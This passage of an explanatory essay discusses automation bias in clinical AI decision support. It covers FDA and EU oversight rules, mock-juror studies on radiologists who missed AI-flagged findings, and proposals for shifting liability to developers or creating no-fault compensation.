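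A better argument for exempting drug alerts is that software can do far more good than harm if it is usually right, even if people rarely catch its mistakes. In Lyell's experiment, correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. A full device review might delay such software or make it more expensive. But this argument depends on how accurate the software is and how clinicians respond to it, and a company does not have to measure either to qualify for the exemption.

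In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises that such devices can produce false statements that look entirely credible. The agency proposes to treat a function that works under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is asking whether risks differ when generalists rather than specialists use a device. In the experiments, medical students deferred to wrong advice about skin diseases more than physicians did, which suggests that they may.

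The paper also proposes testing generative devices in roughly the way medical boards test doctors, first on knowledge and safety and then under clinical conditions. One option for the second stage is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on real cases without affecting care. This would measure how often the device is wrong but not how often clinicians would follow its errors, because they do not act on its output.

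### Human oversight in the European Union

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that this right covers decisions about access to health services, and that human involvement must be meaningful. The person reviewing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs whatever the software proposes would hardly meet that standard.

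The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI-based medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on the output.

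This duty was originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias helps only a little. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A doctor who knows about the bias and has the power to reverse an output still has to work out which of the day's many outputs is wrong.

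Article 14 relies less on the clinician than the American exemption does. In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the advice can help exempt software from device regulation. In the EU, systems subject to the oversight duty must also meet requirements on accuracy and risk management, which still apply if clinicians catch fewer errors than lawmakers expected.

### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

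In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked 282 participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's flag.

The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading did not help the patient. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for visible effort. Reading the scan before seeing the advice may also make a radiologist less likely to follow wrong advice, but this study measured only blame.

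*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on another of the group's studies, published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bettelheim does not give the percentages for when the AI missed it, so the size of the effect is unclear from the article.

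Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those and 98 of the 980 without one. Only 16% of its flags are right, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct. But a jury sees only the case in which she was wrong, and if it doesn't know the error rate, it may think any careful doctor would have heeded the flag.

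These trials were simulated, and the participants had nothing at stake. A real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Few malpractice claims reach a jury, but fear of such a verdict could still change how doctors practise.

### How fear of blame can raise deference

The clinician's legal risk depends on what she does with the advice and on whether the advice was right.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
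|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | The patient benefits and has no reason to sue | The patient may sue, but she can point out that the AI agreed with her |
| **She overrides it** | The patient may sue, and the AI's output is evidence against her | The patient benefits, and probably nobody notices |

A clinician who correctly overrides wrong advice gains no legal benefit, because an unharmed patient does not sue. To a clinician who fears a lawsuit, following the advice will often look safer even when she doubts it, as it did to the endocrinologist with the benign-looking thyroid nodule. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves.

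This fear would raise the uptake of both right advice (*r*) and wrong advice (*w*), since the clinician does not know which she has been given. Suppose it raises both by 0.1 in the worked example. With the machine that is 90% accurate, she corrects 18 more errors per 1,000 cases and makes eight more errors because of the machine's advice, so her accuracy rises from 88.4% to 89.4%. With the machine that is 60% accurate, she corrects 12 more and makes 32 more, so her accuracy falls from 77.6% to 75.6%, which means that fear of blame would do the most harm to patients for whom the tool is least accurate.

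Fear of being sued could also lead radiologists to search less for what the software has missed. If jurors are more lenient when the AI also overlooked the cancer, a radiologist has less legal reason to keep looking at an image the AI left unmarked.

The mock-jury studies did not measure any of these effects on doctors. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their accuracy, although an on-screen statement is a weak substitute for the threat of a lawsuit. Fear of liability may also lead a physician to reject unusual advice, whether it is right or wrong, because she may be liable for following advice that departs from the standard of care.

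### The clinician as the one who answers

In the traditional view, the clinician is responsible for the decision because she made it. She has examined the patient, she can refuse the advice, and her liability gives her a reason to check it. The patient also has an obvious person to sue. Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of malpractice, that current UK law allows courts to hold doctors fully responsible for harm caused by an AI's error. In one of its examples, a system wrongly recommends a higher dose of the blood thinner warfarin, and the patient then has a severe bleed.

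Software companies have an interest in leaving clinicians responsible for catching errors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Holm and colleagues call it a "legal fiction" that such systems are only advisory. They argue that clinicians cannot catch most errors made by a system that performs better than they do, so blaming them is often unfair. Relying on clinicians' liability may also leave injured patients without compensation. In English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their view is logical. If most careful doctors would have followed the advice, the injured patient has nobody to hold at fault. Holm and colleagues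 point out the odd result that better software would harm fewer patients but leave those it did harm with less chance of compensation.

### Moving liability to developers and hospitals

Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb the legal consequences of errors in systems they have little control over. The term "liability sink" is modeled on a heat sink, which draws heat away from the rest of a machine. On this view, more of the liability should fall on the companies that design the software and the hospitals that choose it, since they can test it on thousands of cases, which a clinician cannot do.

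The AMA adopted a similar position in November 2026. Bettelheim reports that it wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Developers would have to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required physicians to use the product. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot verify.

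The AMA has an interest in protecting its members, but its example is fair, because a clinician cannot detect an error without evidence that contradicts it. However, the words "as intended" could exclude many of the cases for which physicians want protection. A developer that relies on the American exemption intends the clinician to review the basis for each recommendation independently. If a physician followed wrong advice without doing so, the developer could argue that she had not used the product as intended.

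Suing the developer is difficult too. Under strict product liability, a patient needs to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Holm and colleagues doubt that an occasional error makes a program defective. Two programs could each diagnose 97% of patients correctly and fail on different people, and both would be working as well as anyone could expect. Holm and colleagues also noted in 2021 that some countries might not count software as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has since settled that point within the EU by including software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

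A more limited reform would leave liability with clinicians but change how courts judge them. Lam's *Automation Bias and the Future of Clinical Responsibility* proposes protecting a physician who overrides an AI if she can give a reasonable clinical rationale, while leaving her liable for foreseeable harm if she follows it blindly. This would remove some of the pressure to defer to the AI. It would also protect some physicians who rejected correct advice for a plausible reason, so it would probably lower both *r* and *w*.

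### Compensation without finding fault

Holm and colleagues propose compensating patients without deciding who was to blame. A patient would need to show only that the outcome of care was unexpected and harmful. Nobody would have to establish why the software failed, or whether another doctor would have followed it. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for personal injuries since 1974, and Sweden and Denmark have similar systems for medical injuries. For AI errors, the state and developers could pay into a fund, which could recover money from a developer whose faulty design caused the harm.

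This approach fits the evidence on machine-induced errors better than a negligence claim does, because such errors often involve no carelessness. It would also give clinicians less reason to hide that they had followed wrong advice, so they might report more of these errors.

The main objection to no-fault schemes is cost, since many more patients would qualify for payment. Critics also argue that people take less care when nobody is blamed, though the fund's power to recover money from developers would keep some pressure on them. Patients can also claim only if someone recognises that the harm was unexpected. A woman whose cancer appears a year after a clear mammogram may assume that it was not there at the time, and never claim.
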